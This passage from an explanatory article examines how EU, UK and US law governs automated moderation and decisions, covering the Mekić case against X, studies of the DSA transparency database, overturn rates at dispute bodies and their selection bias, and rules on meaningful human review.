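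Courts can also enforce the rules. X restricted the visibility of Danny Mekić's account after its software linked his post about a proposed EU law against child sexual abuse to the abuse itself. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court found that X had not given him an adequate statement of reasons or a proper way to reach a person. In a related case, the court treated the restriction as an automated decision under the GDPR. Mekić researches technology law, and few banned users could bring two lawsuits as he did.

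### What the public database can reveal

Platforms must also send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public database that the Commission opened in September 2023. Each entry records whether software detected the content and whether the decision was fully, partly or not automated.

In *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2024), Chiara Drolsbach and Nicolas Pröllochs analysed all 156 million entries that social media platforms submitted over two months in late 2023. Platforms had found and decided most of the cases by automated means, but X reported using no automation. TikTok reported more than 350 times as many decisions per user as X. The gap may reflect real differences in moderation, but also differences in what each company counts as a decision.

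In *The Digital Services Act Transparency Database*, Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci examined 353 million entries from the eight largest social media platforms in the database's first 100 days. They found that a considerable share of the data was inconsistent and that X's entries had the most inconsistencies. X's report that its moderation was purely manual is therefore weak evidence that people made its decisions.

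Both studies cover the first months of a new reporting duty, before most platforms had replaced older classifiers with language models, so they can't show how much agents do now. Even with better reporting, two problems would remain. The entries don't include the posts, so nobody can use them to check whether a decision was right. And "partly automated" could describe a decision a moderator spent ten minutes on or one where the moderator approved a recommendation in two seconds. Recording how long the reviewer spent would help outsiders judge whether review was meaningful more than the present three categories do.

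### How often independent bodies disagree with platforms

A user can also take a case to an independent dispute body under Article 21 of the DSA. National regulators certify these bodies, the platforms pay most of the cost, and their decisions aren't binding. The Commission reported that in the first half of 2025 the bodies handled more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of closed cases.

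Appeals Centre Europe, a body in Dublin, reported a higher rate in September 2025, having found against the platform in over three-quarters of more than 1,500 disputes. But that total includes default decisions, in which the user wins because the platform didn't hand over the content. Defaults are good evidence that platforms don't cooperate, but they don't show whether the moderation was right. For example, if 50 of 100 decisions were defaults and the centre overturned 26 of the 50 posts it examined, the overall rate would be 76%, but the rate for the examined posts would be 52%.

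Even the overturn rate for examined posts isn't an error rate for all moderation, because users choose which cases to bring. Suppose a platform makes a million removals and 2% are wrong. If users take one in 100 of the wrong removals and one in 10,000 of the correct ones to a dispute body, it receives 200 wrong removals and 98 correct ones. A body that made no mistakes would then overturn 67% of its cases, although the platform was right 98% of the time.

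Selection can also work the other way, because users with easy cases may win their complaints inside the platform, leaving dispute bodies with borderline ones. These bodies have an incentive to side with users, who choose where to take a dispute and may prefer a body that often does so.

The Commission also reports that users have challenged 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems and that platforms reversed about 30% of them. These figures have the same selection bias, but they still mean that platforms acknowledged nearly 50 million mistakes. To estimate the error rate, someone independent would need to judge a random sample of all decisions, with the posts attached. The dispute bodies have the expertise to do this, but Article 21 gives them only the cases that users bring.

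### Britain and the United States

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since relaxed its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a company can generally let software make significant decisions alone if it has a lawful basis for using the data. The company must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a person to intervene. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

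For many decisions, the British Act moves human review from before the decision to after it, much as the DSA does for platforms. A British bank may have more freedom than an EU one to let an agent restrict an account, but a customer who can't pay rent needs an answer within hours, and human intervention may take longer. The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", so a token human approval doesn't exempt a British company from the safeguards either.

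The United States has no general federal rule like Article 22, but some laws cover specific decisions. For instance, a lender that refuses credit must give its main reasons, even if a complex model made the decision. The Constitution requires public bodies, such as Michigan's unemployment agency, to provide due process. Private platforms have no comparable duty to have a person review a complaint about a ban.

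Some US states have gone further. From January 2027, California's privacy regulations will require businesses that use automated technology for certain significant decisions, including some financial ones, to notify people and in many cases let them opt out. These duties don't apply if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. But California's privacy law exempts personal data covered by the federal financial privacy law, which includes much of the data a bank's fraud agent would use.
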